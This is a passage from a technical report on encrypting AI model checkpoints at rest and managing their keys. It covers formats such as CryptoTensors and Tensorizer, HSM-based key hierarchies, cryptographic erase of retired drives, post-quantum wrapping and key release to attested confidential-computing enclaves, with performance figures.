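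### CryptoTensors

Developers can use an existing format. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends Safetensors, the AI company Hugging Face's widely used format for model weights.

A Safetensors file begins with 8 bytes that give the length of its header. The header is readable text that lists each tensor's name, number format, shape and position in the file. The numbers themselves follow, without gaps. CryptoTensors encrypts the numbers, leaves the header readable and adds four fields to the header's metadata:

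- `__crypto_keys__` identifies the master key (the wrapping key, in the terms used here) and the key for checking the signature. It gives a place to fetch each one, such as a local file, a web address or a key broker, which is a service that releases keys to programs that meet set conditions. The field contains no secret keys.
- `__encryption__` has an entry for each encrypted tensor. The entry contains the tensor's nonce and tag, its wrapped data key, and a second nonce and tag that belong to the wrapping.
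- `__policy__` contains access rules written in Rego, a language for such rules. The program that loads the file checks the local rules, and the key broker checks the remote ones before it releases the master key.
- `__signature__` contains a digital signature over the rest of the header.

When the software saves a model, it generates a random data key for each tensor, encrypts the tensor and wraps the key. It then signs the finished header. Because the nonces and tags are in the header, the encrypted tensors take up the same space as the originals. An ordinary Safetensors loader can open the file, but the tensor values it reads are meaningless. A CryptoTensors loader first checks the signature and the rules, then obtains the master key, and decrypts each tensor the first time a program uses it.

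Using a fresh key for every tensor and every save protects against repeated nonces across hosts and resumed jobs. The design that Zhu and colleagues tested encrypts each tensor as a single GCM message, which limits a tensor to 64 GiB, or about 17 billion 32-bit numbers. Sharding usually keeps tensors far smaller. Version 2 of the format, which the open-source CryptoTensors library now offers, encrypts each tensor in chunks of 2 MiB. The library makes each chunk's nonce by adding the chunk's number to a base nonce, and stops with an error if the sum overflows.

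The source code of CryptoTensors 0.2.3 leaves the associated data empty, so the encryption doesn't tie a tensor to its name, run or step. The signature partly makes up for this by covering the tensor names together with the encryption details. To protect the run and step, a developer has to add them to the header and make the loader check them. The loader should also accept only signing keys that are already trusted, because Zhu and colleagues have it look up the signing key through the header, and a forger who rewrote the header could point it to a different key.

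The library can also rewrap the data keys in a file's header without re-encrypting the tensors. As with any rewrapping, the old header may remain on the drive.

### Tensorizer and general-purpose formats

The main alternative for model weights is *Tensorizer*, from CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs. It is designed to load models quickly over a network, and it encrypts weights in chunks with a modified form of XSalsa20-Poly1305, a different cipher with its own tags. XSalsa20 normally takes a 24-byte nonce, which is long enough to choose at random without a realistic risk of repeats. CoreWeave still maintains the software and released *tensorizer 2.12.1* (2026) in April. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, can load these files and supports their encryption, according to its *Loading models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer*.

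CoreWeave warns that Tensorizer encrypts and authenticates only the weights, and doesn't protect against reordered or missing chunks. It therefore protects a retired drive about as well as CryptoTensors does, but is weaker when a host restores a checkpoint. A developer could fix this by adding a signed list of the file's chunks. Zhu and colleagues also criticise Tensorizer's limited key management, though they were promoting a competing format.

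General-purpose file encryption formats are a third option. The IETF's SAFE draft divides a file into blocks that a reader can decrypt independently, and wraps the content key separately for each recipient. Fábrega and colleagues designed FLOE with the data company Snowflake, which planned to use it in production. FLOE uses random nonces to comply with FIPS, and puts each segment's number and a last-segment flag in the associated data. It also derives new keys as it works through a file, so one master key can protect far more data. Both formats encrypt the whole file as plain bytes, including any header, without distinguishing individual tensors.

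### What a readable header reveals

Both CryptoTensors and Tensorizer leave the names, number formats and shapes of the tensors readable. Someone who buys a retired drive can use these to work out the model's number of layers, their width, the vocabulary size, the total number of parameters and, in a mixture of experts, the number of experts. In a full checkpoint, the names will probably also show which optimizer the developer used.

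None of this lets the buyer run the model, but many developers treat the architecture as a trade secret. A developer who considers the architecture sensitive can't claim that all sensitive data was encrypted before it reached the drive.

A CryptoTensors header can also contain the key broker's address, the names of the keys and the rules for releasing them, which would help someone who has the ciphertext look for the key. Tensorizer's readable metadata includes hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. If the hashes are computed from the plaintext, a buyer could check whether a tensor matches one they already have, but couldn't reconstruct an unknown one.

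An owner should assume that anyone who buys a retired drive can read the header of a CryptoTensors file. The library's documentation states at one point that the entire header is encrypted, but this contradicts the original design and the library's file format, which requires the header to begin with a readable brace.

Zhu and colleagues left the header readable because, they argue, encrypting the whole file would force a loader to decrypt all of it before finding a single tensor. That is true if the software encrypts the file as one long message, but not if it encrypts the file in chunks. A program can then decrypt the first few chunks, read the header, and fetch only the other chunks it needs. Encrypting the header does make the file incompatible with ordinary tools. This matters for a model that a company distributes to customers, but much less for a training checkpoint that only the developer's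 own software will read, so whole-file encryption is the better choice for such checkpoints. The storage system will still show file names and sizes, so the names shouldn't describe the model.

### Encrypting only some of the tensors

CryptoTensors lets users encrypt only the tensors they choose. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this can provide strong confidentiality with little overhead, citing research in which a small fraction of the weights accounted for most of a model's predictive power. However, their experiment measured only the overhead. When they encrypted a random 10% of the 399 tensors in Qwen3-8B, an open model, saving took about 5% longer. They didn't try to rebuild the model from the unencrypted 90%, and a random choice may well miss the most important weights.

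*PrivDNN* (2026) tests such a reconstruction. The simulated attacker knows the architecture and the readable weights, resets the encrypted ones, and then trains either the missing weights or the whole model on a limited set of samples. In most cases the recovered model performed noticeably worse than the original. That is encouraging for *PrivDNN*'s setting, where the attacker is a customer with little data, but a government that has bought a drive may have plenty of data, its own computing cluster and several years.

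*LoREnc* (2026), which covers models that run on users' own devices, makes a similarly limited claim. Its method is meant to resist attacks such as limited fine-tuning in practice, but the paper doesn't claim that recovery is cryptographically impossible. The test for releasing a drive requires that stronger property, because the owner can't improve the protection after the drive leaves.

The optimizer state in a checkpoint contains the 32-bit master copy of the weights. A developer who encrypts the weights but not the optimizer state leaves a more precise copy than the one they encrypted readable on the drive.

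Encrypting a tenth of the tensors could leave 90% of the model exposed, far more than the portion RAND thought might already be dangerous. Partial encryption also fails the test for release because the drive receives sensitive data in plaintext. Only tensors identical to those in a published model can stay unencrypted, because a buyer could download them anyway.

Encrypting only some of the weights makes more sense in *PrivDNN*, which uses a form of encryption that allows calculations on encrypted weights. These calculations are extremely slow, so encrypting fewer weights saves a lot of time. Ordinary storage encryption is so fast that encrypting fewer weights saves little time.

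### What encryption costs

Zhu and colleagues timed six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on one server with 512 GB of memory and a single hard disk. They repeated each measurement 20 times. The results for the largest model were:

| Qwen3-32B | Plain Safetensors | CryptoTensors, encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from PyTorch | 76.9 s | 150.4 s |
| Reading all tensors into PyTorch | 1.6 s | 95.3 s |
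| Loading in the Transformers library | 21.2 s | 107.7 s |
| Loading in vLLM | 7.6 s | 111.9 s |
| Speed in vLLM once loaded | 43.1 tokens/s | 42.9 tokens/s |

Encryption nearly doubled the saving time, but the cipher accounted for only a small part of the increase. Saving one tensor of about 300 MiB took 0.213 s longer with encryption, of which 0.165 s was spent copying the data into a separate buffer and 0.046 s encrypting it.

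The hard disk probably had little influence on these times. The model takes up about 66 GB, so saving it in 76.9 s works out to about 850 MB/s, several times faster than a single 7,200 rpm disk can write. Most of the data was presumably still in the server's memory when the timing ended. If the timing had included writing all the data to disk, the plain save would have taken much longer, and encryption would have added a smaller percentage to it.

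Encrypting 300 MiB in 0.046 s with 256-bit keys works out to about 6.9 GB/s. For a comparable encryption feature, LMCache (2026), software that stores language models' intermediate results for reuse, gives 4 to 8 GB/s per processor core using AES-GCM with 128-bit keys. (Its sample configuration reads the master key from a file on the server, which would be a poor choice if the drive holding that file later left the facility.) At 6.9 GB/s, a single stream would encrypt the 14 TB checkpoint in about 34 minutes. If 1,000 hosts each encrypted their own 14 GB shard at the same time, they would take about 2 seconds, or 9.5 seconds if they also copied the data as slowly as in the test.

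Most of that copying is avoidable. The CryptoTensors prototype copies each tensor so that it can encrypt the copy and leave the original intact. Training software that saves in the background already copies the shard out of the GPU's memory, and could encrypt that copy directly, as long as it does so before writing anything to a local drive. Encrypting in 4 MiB chunks would also reduce the memory needed, because each encryption thread needs only a small buffer. The prototype's peak memory use rose by half, from 122 to 184 GiB, for the 32B model.

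Encryption adds negligible storage. Zhu and colleagues measured an overhead of about 0.25 KB per tensor, or 178 KB for the whole 32B model. A 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag for every 4 MiB chunk add about 93 MB to the 14 TB checkpoint. LMCache adds 29 bytes per chunk, one byte more than the nonce and tag combined.

Loading slowed much more than saving, at least in the reported figures. Plain Safetensors maps the file into memory, so PyTorch can use the data in place. Reading 66 GB in 1.6 s is possible only if the file is already in the server's memory. The prototype can't use an encrypted file in place, because it has to decrypt the data into a new buffer and then pass it to Python. For the 300 MiB tensor, this took 0.410 s, of which 45% went to copying the ciphertext, 14% to decryption and 41% to turning the result into a Python object. Memory use reached nearly 900 MiB, three times the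 size of the tensor. The current CryptoTensors library lets PyTorch use the decrypted data without the final copy into a Python object, on Python 3.11 or later.

A server that has to read the model from a hard disk at 250 MB/s would need more than four minutes to load the unencrypted file. The extra 94 s would lengthen that by about a third, or less if the program decrypted one chunk while waiting for the next. Once the model was loaded, encryption did not appreciably affect its speed.

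A training job must load its checkpoint each time it resumes. At the prototype's rate, a host would need about 18 seconds to load a 14 GB shard, including 2.5 seconds for decryption. With 466 interruptions in 54 days, as in the Llama 3 training, loading would take less than two and a half hours in total, or under 0.2% of the time. These figures are extrapolated from one server and assume that each host has a spare processor core and that the key management service can serve 1,000 hosts at once when a job restarts.

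## Keeping the keys in hardware security modules

Once a host has encrypted its 14 GB shard, only the 32-byte data key still has to be kept secret. The organisation has to keep that key available for as long as it may want the checkpoint, prevent anyone else from obtaining it, and eventually destroy every copy. Most designs use a key management service backed by hardware security modules (HSMs) to do this.

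### The life of a data key

When the example model's training run saves its checkpoint at step 10,000, the host generates a data key for shard 17 and encrypts the shard with it. The host then sends the key over an encrypted connection to the key management service. The service checks that this host may use the run's wrapping key and passes the data key to an HSM, which encrypts it with the wrapping key. With AES-GCM, the result is 60 bytes: a 12-byte nonce, the 32-byte encrypted key and a 16-byte tag. The host stores this result beside the shard or in a separate index.

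When a job needs the checkpoint, it sends the 60 bytes back. The HSM decrypts them, and the service returns the plaintext data key to the job, which keeps the key in memory while decrypting the shard.

In the meantime, the organisation may rotate the wrapping key by creating a new one for future use. It also backs up its wrapping keys, because losing them would mean losing every checkpoint. When nobody wants the checkpoint any more, the organisation can destroy the data key by deleting every copy of its 60-byte wrapped form. If a copy has left the facility on a retired drive, the organisation has to destroy the wrapping key that decrypts it.

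### What the HSM protects

An HSM stops people from copying the wrapping key. An intruder who controls a training host, or a dishonest administrator of the key service, can still use the key, but only while their access lasts.

Some HSM designs let the key leave the module in encrypted form, although vendors often say that it never leaves. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* (2026), the HSM generates a customer's wrapping key, encrypts it with another key that the HSMs in that region share, and returns the encrypted key. The service encrypts it once more and stores it in an ordinary database. Only an HSM can remove the inner layer, so the key is safe from a thief who copies the database. But destroying the key means deleting records from the database and its backups, which takes longer than wiping a chip.

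The data key has much less protection, because the HSM returns it to the host in usable form. Anyone the service allows to call "unwrap" can get data keys without a copy of the wrapping key. An intruder with a training host's credentials could submit all 1,000 wrapped keys of a checkpoint and receive 32 KB of data keys, which is small enough to stay under a limit on outgoing data. The requests would look the same as those of a restarting job.

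Permission to unwrap therefore needs as much care as the HSM itself. For each request, Google Cloud authenticates the caller, checks its permission for that key, and determines whether to write an audit record. Customers can also require a justification, which they must approve. Predefined roles let customers separate the people who manage keys from the programs that use them.

The organisation can narrow the permission further on a training cluster by giving each run its own wrapping key and disabling that key when the run ends. A stolen credential then no longer opens old checkpoints. The host can also include the run and step in the wrapped key's associated data, so that the log shows which checkpoint each request was for. A thousand unwrap requests when no job has restarted should set off an alarm.

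An HSM could instead decrypt the shards itself and never release the data key. A thief would then have to steal terabytes of weights, which would be very slow if outgoing data were limited. But even at 1 GB per second, which is fast for an HSM, decrypting one 14 TB checkpoint would take almost four hours. A more practical way to limit the key's exposure is to release it only to an enclave whose software has been verified.

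### Google's keys, from data chunk to root

Google runs one of the largest systems of this kind, and Google Cloud's *Default encryption at rest* (2024) describes it in detail. Google's storage systems cut data into chunks of up to several gigabytes and encrypt each chunk with its own AES-256 data key. If somebody updates a chunk, the system encrypts it with a new key. Above the data keys are three more levels:

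| Key | What it encrypts | Where Google keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Data key | One chunk | Wrapped, beside the chunk |
| Wrapping key, one or more per service | Data keys | Keystore, a key service on ordinary production machines |
| Keystore master key | The wrapping keys in Keystore | Root Keystore, on a few dedicated machines in each data centre |
| Root keystore master key | The keys in Root Keystore | In the memory of those dedicated machines, with a backup in safes |

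To read a chunk, the storage system sends the wrapped data key stored with the chunk to Keystore. Keystore checks that the system may use the wrapping key, unwraps the data key and returns it in plaintext. The storage system then decrypts the chunk. Most of Google's storage systems add their own wrapping keys below Keystore's, which keeps delays short.

Each higher level of the key hierarchy has fewer keys on fewer machines. Google replicates Keystore thousands of times so that a data centre can always read its data. Apart from a backup, the root key exists only in the memory of a limited number of specially secured machines. A newly started machine gets the root key from others that are already running. If all of these machines in a region restarted at once, somebody would have to fetch the backup, which Google keeps on secure hardware devices in safes that only a few employees can open.

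HSMs play little part in routine key operations. Keystore is software that protects its wrapping keys by refusing to export them, checking every request and logging each use. Customers who want a wrapping key in an HSM have to choose that option. An AI developer that has a few thousand keys and doesn't need thousands of replicas can more easily put all its wrapping keys in HSMs.

Google Cloud backs up the wrapping keys for disaster recovery and calls them "indefinitely recoverable". This makes sense for a company that must never lose its customers' data, but it would not suit a developer who relies on destroying wrapping keys. The wrapped data keys are stored beside the chunks, so a drive that leaves the facility carries both. As long as anyone can recover the wrapping key, the drive's contents are protected only if that key stays secret.

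Google's drives add another layer of encryption with a separate key that the drive manages. As with any self-encrypting drive, a failed drive can't destroy its key.

### Exports, backups and shared approval

The settings chosen when a wrapping key is created determine whether it can leave its HSM in usable form. PKCS #11, the usual programming interface for HSMs, lets the creator mark a key as extractable. A program with the right permission can then have the HSM wrap that key under a second key and export the result. If the program can also use the second key to decrypt ordinary data, it can submit the wrapped key as data and get it back in plaintext. The wrapping keys for checkpoints should therefore be non-extractable from the start. PKCS #11 also records whether a key has ever been extractable, and an auditor should check this as well as the current setting.

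An imported key has existed outside the HSM, whatever its current settings. Google Cloud lets customers import keys they generated elsewhere, but it can't guarantee the destruction of copies outside its service. Generating the key inside the HSM avoids this problem.

Backups create copies even of non-extractable keys. Many HSMs can copy their keys to a second HSM or a backup device, encrypted so that only a compatible HSM from the same group can load them. Deleting a key from the original HSM does not remove it from earlier backups. Google Cloud also keeps backups, with four days of changes and hourly snapshots, and copies a full backup to disk and archival storage every day. After a customer asks Google to destroy a key, the customer can still restore it for 30 days by default. Copies then remain in backups until the backups expire, although Google can use them only to recover a whole region.

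Chandramouli and Hibbard note in the draft that a cryptographic erase of a self-encrypting drive typically takes a fraction of a second. But an owner who uses a key service must first wait for the last backup to expire.

Some operations are dangerous enough to need approval from several people: exporting a key, restoring a backup, changing who may unwrap, and destroying a key. Many HSMs can require, say, three of five named administrators to approve. A common way to protect a backup is to split its key into five shares with a method devised by the cryptographer Adi Shamir. To split a secret *s*, the HSM picks random numbers *a* and *b* and calculates

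f(x) = s + ax + bx²

for x = 1 to 5, using arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime. Each administrator gets one result. Any three of them determine the curve, and so its value at zero, which is *s*. Two shares reveal nothing, because for every possible secret there is a curve that passes through both. The administrators should combine their shares only inside an HSM, or whoever runs the computer they use could copy the secret.

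Requiring three people to approve every unwrap request is impractical, because a training job has to unwrap a checkpoint to resume after an interruption. The Llama 3 run was interrupted more than eight times a day, presumably sometimes at night. Several people can instead approve the rule that lets a particular training job unwrap its own checkpoints, but this doesn't stop an intruder who has taken over that job.

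### What FIPS 140-3 validation shows

Buyers of HSMs usually look for a FIPS 140-3 certificate. An accredited laboratory tests the module against the standard, and a programme run by NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reviews the results and issues the certificate. The standard has four security levels. At level 3, a common choice for HSMs that hold valuable keys, the module must authenticate each operator individually and erase its unprotected keys if someone opens a removable cover.

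A certificate applies to a particular version and configuration of a module. According to NIST's *Validated Modules*, the standard sets no supply-chain requirements, so the programme doesn't assess the supplier's reliability or ownership. A developer worried about leading state-level attackers has to investigate those separately. The certificate also can't cover the organisation's own rules, such as which hosts may call "unwrap", or what a host does with the data key afterwards.

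The conditions attached to a certificate, which NIST's *Caveats* lists, can matter as much as the level. Some certificates apply only when the module runs in an approved mode, or after the owner has configured it as its security policy specifies. Others give no assurance about the minimum strength of the keys the module generates, because the randomness comes from outside it. A similar caveat covers keys the owner loads from elsewhere. Anyone relying on an HSM to generate wrapping keys should avoid a module with the caveat about outside randomness.

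Many certificates in use were issued under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* scheduled all FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to a historical list in September 2026. US agencies may keep using modules on that list in existing systems but shouldn't include them in new ones. In April 2026, Google Cloud still described its HSMs as validated to FIPS 140-2 level 3, so a customer who needs current validation should look up the certificate.

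Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), US federal agencies must treat data encrypted with non-validated cryptography as unprotected plaintext. A retired drive full of soundly encrypted shards therefore doesn't qualify for release if an unvalidated library encrypted them. Private developers don't have to follow this rule, and a missing certificate doesn't make AES weaker.

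### When the key service is down

A training job needs the key service only to wrap new keys when it saves a checkpoint and to unwrap old ones when it restarts. Llama 3's training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about once every 2.8 hours. If the interruptions came at random, a one-hour outage of the key service would have about a 30% chance of coinciding with at least one, and the whole cluster would then have to wait for its keys.

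The usual remedy is to run several copies of the service. Google Cloud can answer from a local snapshot up to two hours old if its main database is slow or unavailable. The organisation must later delete keys from every additional copy as well.

The coordinator of a training run can keep saving checkpoints during a short outage of the key service if it has requested new data keys in advance, each with its wrapped copy. With one key per checkpoint and a save every half hour, a day's supply is 48 keys. The coordinator can also keep the latest checkpoint's key in memory, so that hosts can restart without asking the service. An intruder who reads the coordinator's memory would get all of these keys, so the stock should be small.

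Training software must not respond to an outage by saving in plaintext. One unencrypted checkpoint would put about 14 GB of readable data on each of the pool's 1,000 drives, and the first premise of the release test would then be false for all of them. The software should instead keep the checkpoint in other hosts' memory until the service returns, or pause training.

### Re-wrapping and re-encryption

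Organisations often rotate their keys every 90 days or every year, but this usually doesn't protect drives that have already left the facility. Google Cloud's *Key rotation* explains that rotation creates a new version of a key but doesn't re-encrypt any data or disable the old version. According to Google Cloud's *CMEK key rotation*, the old version has to stay active because the service still needs it to decrypt the data keys wrapped with it.

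The organisation can also re-wrap the existing data keys by unwrapping each one with the old wrapping key and wrapping it again with the new one. For the example checkpoint, this replaces 1,000 wrapped keys of 60 bytes each, or 60 KB in total. The 14 TB of ciphertext and the data keys themselves stay the same.

Re-wrapping the data keys does not protect a drive that has already left the facility with the old wrapped keys on it until the organisation destroys every copy of the old wrapping key. Even then, the data keys still exist, wrapped under the new key, and anyone who steals them from a running job can decrypt the drive.

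With re-encryption, the organisation decrypts the data and encrypts it again under new data keys. It can then destroy the old keys, because none of the data it still holds is encrypted under them. Destroying them makes the ciphertext on the released drive permanently unreadable, provided nobody copied the old keys first.

Vendors use these words loosely. According to Google Cloud, when a customer rotates a key, its Spanner database re-encrypts the data key (re-wrapping, in the terms used here), while Cloud Storage uses the new key version only for new objects. Neither service changes the data keys for data already stored.

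### Two ways to achieve cryptographic erase

When a drive fails in the 1,000-drive pool, the organisation can re-encrypt every live checkpoint that had a share on it. Re-encrypting one checkpoint means reading 14 TB and writing 14 TB. With the work spread over 1,000 hard disks running at 250 MB/s each, the read and the write take 56 seconds each, or just under two minutes in total if nothing else uses the pool. If the failed drive had shares of 100 live checkpoints, re-encrypting them all takes about three hours. Re-encrypting a pool full of live data would take about 67 hours.

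If the wrapped data keys left the facility on the drive, the organisation must also destroy the wrapping key. It first has to re-wrap every other data key it still needs under a new wrapping key, which is quick, so that it can destroy the old one without losing those data keys.

One round of re-encryption covers all the drives that have left the pool by then, so the organisation can collect failed drives in a cage and re-encrypt once a quarter. For 100 live checkpoints, this would take about 12 hours a year with the pool running at full speed. However, a drive might have to wait three months, which could be too long for a warranty claim.

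The organisation has to re-encrypt only the lost drive's 14 GB shard of each live checkpoint if the storage system puts each shard on a single drive, with any replicas on other drives, and each shard has an independent data key. This doesn't work if the hosts derived the shard keys from one checkpoint key, because anyone with that key can derive the lost shard's key again.

The storage server can encrypt the data a second time, with a key that it uses for only one drive and never stores on that drive. When a technician removes the drive, the organisation destroys the drive's key. The data keys can stay in use, because nobody can remove the outer layer of encryption to reach the ciphertext that those keys decrypt.

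Encrypting a drive's 14 GB share a second time takes one processor core about 2 seconds, while writing it to a hard disk takes 56 seconds. The outer layer can use AES-XTS, and the server can encrypt the 28 keys recommended for a 30 TB drive with one wrapping key for that drive. Linux's disk encryption can do this if the administrator stores its header, which contains the wrapped key, on another device.

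| For the 14 TB checkpoint | Re-encrypt the surviving data | One key per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work at each save | None | About 2 s of one core per drive |
| Work when a drive leaves | Read and write 14 TB for each live checkpoint that had a share on it | Destroy that drive's key |
| Spare space needed | 14 TB while a checkpoint is being replaced | None |
| What can delay release | The re-encryption, then the expiry of backups of the old keys | The expiry of backups of the drive's key |
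| Drives that have already left | Covered once the old keys are gone | Covered only if they had their own key from the start |

Drive keys are also easier to destroy promptly, because losing one by mistake does little harm. The pool has to survive drive failures, so it can rebuild the contents of a drive whose key is lost. The organisation can therefore keep drive keys in two or three HSMs that copy changes to each other, with no long-lived backups. A fault that deleted all the drive keys at once would destroy the pool's data, so any checkpoint worth keeping needs a copy in another pool with separate keys.

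The outer layer, like a self-encrypting drive, also protects data that other programs write in plaintext, as long as the server has encrypted the whole drive since its first use. One key per drive is better for a pool that regularly loses drives. Re-encryption suits a pool without per-drive keys, or one whose owner is retiring many drives together and has few live checkpoints to move.

### Quantum computers and wrapped keys

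If a released drive holds a data key wrapped with RSA or elliptic curves, future quantum computers could run algorithms that threaten that wrapping far more than the shard's AES encryption.

The best known general quantum attack on AES is Grover's algorithm, which finds one key among *N* in about (π/4)√*N* steps. For AES-256 that is

(π/4) × 2¹²⁸ ≈ 2.7 × 10³⁸ steps

A quantum computer that tried a billion keys per second, far faster than realistic designs, would need about 10²² years to find an AES-256 key. A million such computers would finish only 1,000 times sooner. For a 128-bit key, one computer would need about 460 years, and a million would need about six months. That is still no realistic threat, and Google Cloud considers even AES-128 resistant to quantum attack, but AES-256 requires little more computation and leaves a far larger margin.

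RSA and elliptic-curve methods depend on mathematical problems that Shor's quantum algorithm can solve efficiently. With a large enough quantum computer, an attacker could work out the private key from the public key and use it to unwrap the data key. Somewhat longer RSA or elliptic-curve keys would delay this only slightly.

Destroying the RSA private key doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can recalculate the private key from the public key, which was never secret. A cryptographic erase that relies on destroying an RSA or elliptic-curve key may therefore be reversible one day. The owner can't fix a drive that has already left by re-wrapping the keys with a better method, because the old wrapped key is still on the drive.

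The simplest solution is to wrap data keys with AES-256 inside the HSM, as in the procedure above. A developer who controls both the hosts and the key service has little need for public-key wrapping. Its main advantage is that a host can wrap a key without contacting the service, so the host can keep saving checkpoints during an outage.

For designs that need this, NIST standardised a replacement, ML-KEM, as FIPS 203 in August 2024. The host uses the service's public key to produce a fresh 32-byte secret and a ciphertext from which only the holder of the private key can recover that secret. It then wraps the data key with the secret, using AES-256, and stores the wrapped key with the ciphertext. The strongest version, ML-KEM-1024, adds 1,568 bytes per wrapped key, or about 1.6 MB for the example checkpoint's 1,000 shards.

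ML-KEM is much newer than RSA, and someone may still find a weakness in it. A host can protect against this by deriving the wrapping secret from both ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve exchange, so that an attacker has to break both. This is worth doing for released drives because nobody can upgrade them later. In 2025 NIST also selected HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM.

The connection to the key service needs the same protection. When a host requests a data key, the plaintext key crosses the network inside an encrypted connection. If that connection relies on elliptic curves alone, an eavesdropper can record it today, buy the drive when it is retired, and decrypt both once a suitable quantum computer exists. Modern versions of TLS, the standard protocol for such connections, can combine ML-KEM with an elliptic curve. Google Cloud reports that Google has added post-quantum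 cryptography to its internal protocol.

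## Giving keys only to verified enclaves

An HSM protects the wrapping key, but whenever a job loads a checkpoint, the data key still ends up in the host's ordinary memory, where anyone with administrator rights can read it.

An enclave isolates the data key from the rest of the machine, and the key service can check which software the enclave is running before releasing the key. A thief with a stolen credential can then no longer unwrap a checkpoint's 1,000 data keys without also proving that the request comes from approved software on approved hardware.

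On servers, an enclave is usually a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM. The processor encrypts the VM's memory with keys that the server's own operating system never has. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects individual programs instead.

### How a key reaches an enclave

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* is part of a 2026 reference architecture for running one company's encrypted model on another company's servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a similar design. (Pattern Labs, a security company, has since renamed itself Irregular.) Combining the two gives this procedure:

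1. **Preparation.** The developer builds and signs the VM's software image and encrypts the weights. It gives the key service the key and a policy for releasing it.
2. **Measured boot.** As the VM starts, the hardware records hashes of the software it loads. Changing a single byte of the image changes these measurements.
3. **Challenge.** The verifier, a program that will judge the evidence, sends the VM a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
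4. **Reports.** The processor signs a report that contains the measurements and the random number. The GPU signs another about its own firmware and settings. The enclave also generates a temporary key pair and puts the public key in the processor's report.
5. **Verification.** The verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurements with reference values, which are the measurements the developer expects. It rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features and revoked certificates, among other things.
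6. **Policy decision.** The key service confirms who is asking and what the verifier concluded, and decides whether this workload may have this key.
7. **Delivery.** The service encrypts the data key with the temporary public key. The host passes the message on but can't read it.
8. **Decryption.** The enclave reads the ciphertext from storage, decrypts it in protected memory and sends the weights to the GPU over an encrypted link.

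The delivery step relies on public-key encryption, so it needs post-quantum protection as much as the connection to the key service does.

Confidential Containers, an open-source project, automates these steps for Kubernetes, the usual software for running programs across a cluster. It puts each group of containers in its own small confidential VM. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, an agent inside the VM sends the reports to a key broker, which forwards them to an attestation service. That service checks them against the reference values and may use NVIDIA's or Intel's online service to check the hardware. If everything matches, the broker gives the agent a token, which the agent exchanges for the key. A program called the Confidential Data Hub then passes the key to the application in plaintext, so a bug in the application could leak the key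 as well as the weights.

### Who must be trusted

Attestation shows which software is running, but not that the software is safe, so each step still depends on somebody.

| Step | Who must be trusted | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the image | The people and tools that build it | A malicious image passes every check and receives the key |
| Boot and reports | The makers of the processor and GPU | Someone forges a report |
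| Verification | Whoever maintains the reference values, and any vendor service the verifier asks | The verifier accepts an image with a known flaw |
| Policy decision | The key service's administrators | One edit gives the key to an ordinary program |
| Decryption | The authors of the software in the enclave | The program leaks the key or writes plaintext to a drive |

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a design in which the company that runs the servers is trusted to launch the VM correctly, operate the platform as approved and keep the service available, but is not trusted with unencrypted weights or keys. It states that the design doesn't protect against malicious images, vulnerable code in the VM, compromised administrators of the key service, side channels or physical attacks.

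NVIDIA divides these roles among several companies. An AI developer with its own cluster performs nearly all of them itself, so it has to assign them to different people. If one administrator can change the image, the reference values and the release policy, the enclave provides little protection against that administrator.

Security also depends on where the key service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a cloud provider's key service the most convenient option, but an attacker who took over the developer's cloud administrator account could find the encrypted files, edit the policy and decrypt the weights. Running the service on the developer's own machine avoids that risk, but such a service is hard to build well. The developer can also run the key service inside the enclave, so the key never leaves it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively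 require this. It is difficult in practice because some enclaves have no persistent storage, so the key is lost when the machine restarts.

They also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a system needs to decrypt the weights. This isn't practical for a training run that restarts several times a day, but it can work for the keys to finished runs, which protect the data on many retired drives.

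When a developer retires an enclave image because of a security flaw, it must also remove that image from the key release policy. Otherwise an attacker can start the old image, exploit the flaw and collect keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. The buyer of a retired drive can wait years for somebody to discover such a flaw.

### What current GPUs protect, and the cost

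ACM Queue describes how NVIDIA's H100 starts through a measured boot, opens an encrypted session with the enclave on the main processor and signs its own report. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) explains that hardware firewalls then block the host from a region of the GPU's memory. The newer Blackwell generation can also encrypt traffic between the GPUs in a server. In both generations, the weights pass through the main processor's enclave first, so the GPU's protection depends on that enclave.

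In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads with confidential mode on and off, using one server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX.

| Workload | Slowdown in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Running a model on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Running a large model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
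| Running the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10–13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The arithmetic hardly slows down, and most of the slowdown comes from communication. Each command the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, and a program that sent about 185 commands per step lost 2.28 ms on every step. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. Standard software also loses time because the GPU waits while results travel back to the processor, which a software patch can fix. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs reduces its bandwidth by 10–18%, and software can limit the effect only by sending less data.

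Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which publishes attestation tools, so they have an interest in reporting low figures. But they also reported the high ones, and other results fall within the same range. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that throughput fell by 17.7% for one model and 21.1% for another. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reported under 1% extra latency for a 32-billion-parameter model with long inputs. A developer should therefore measure its own software before planning for either extreme.

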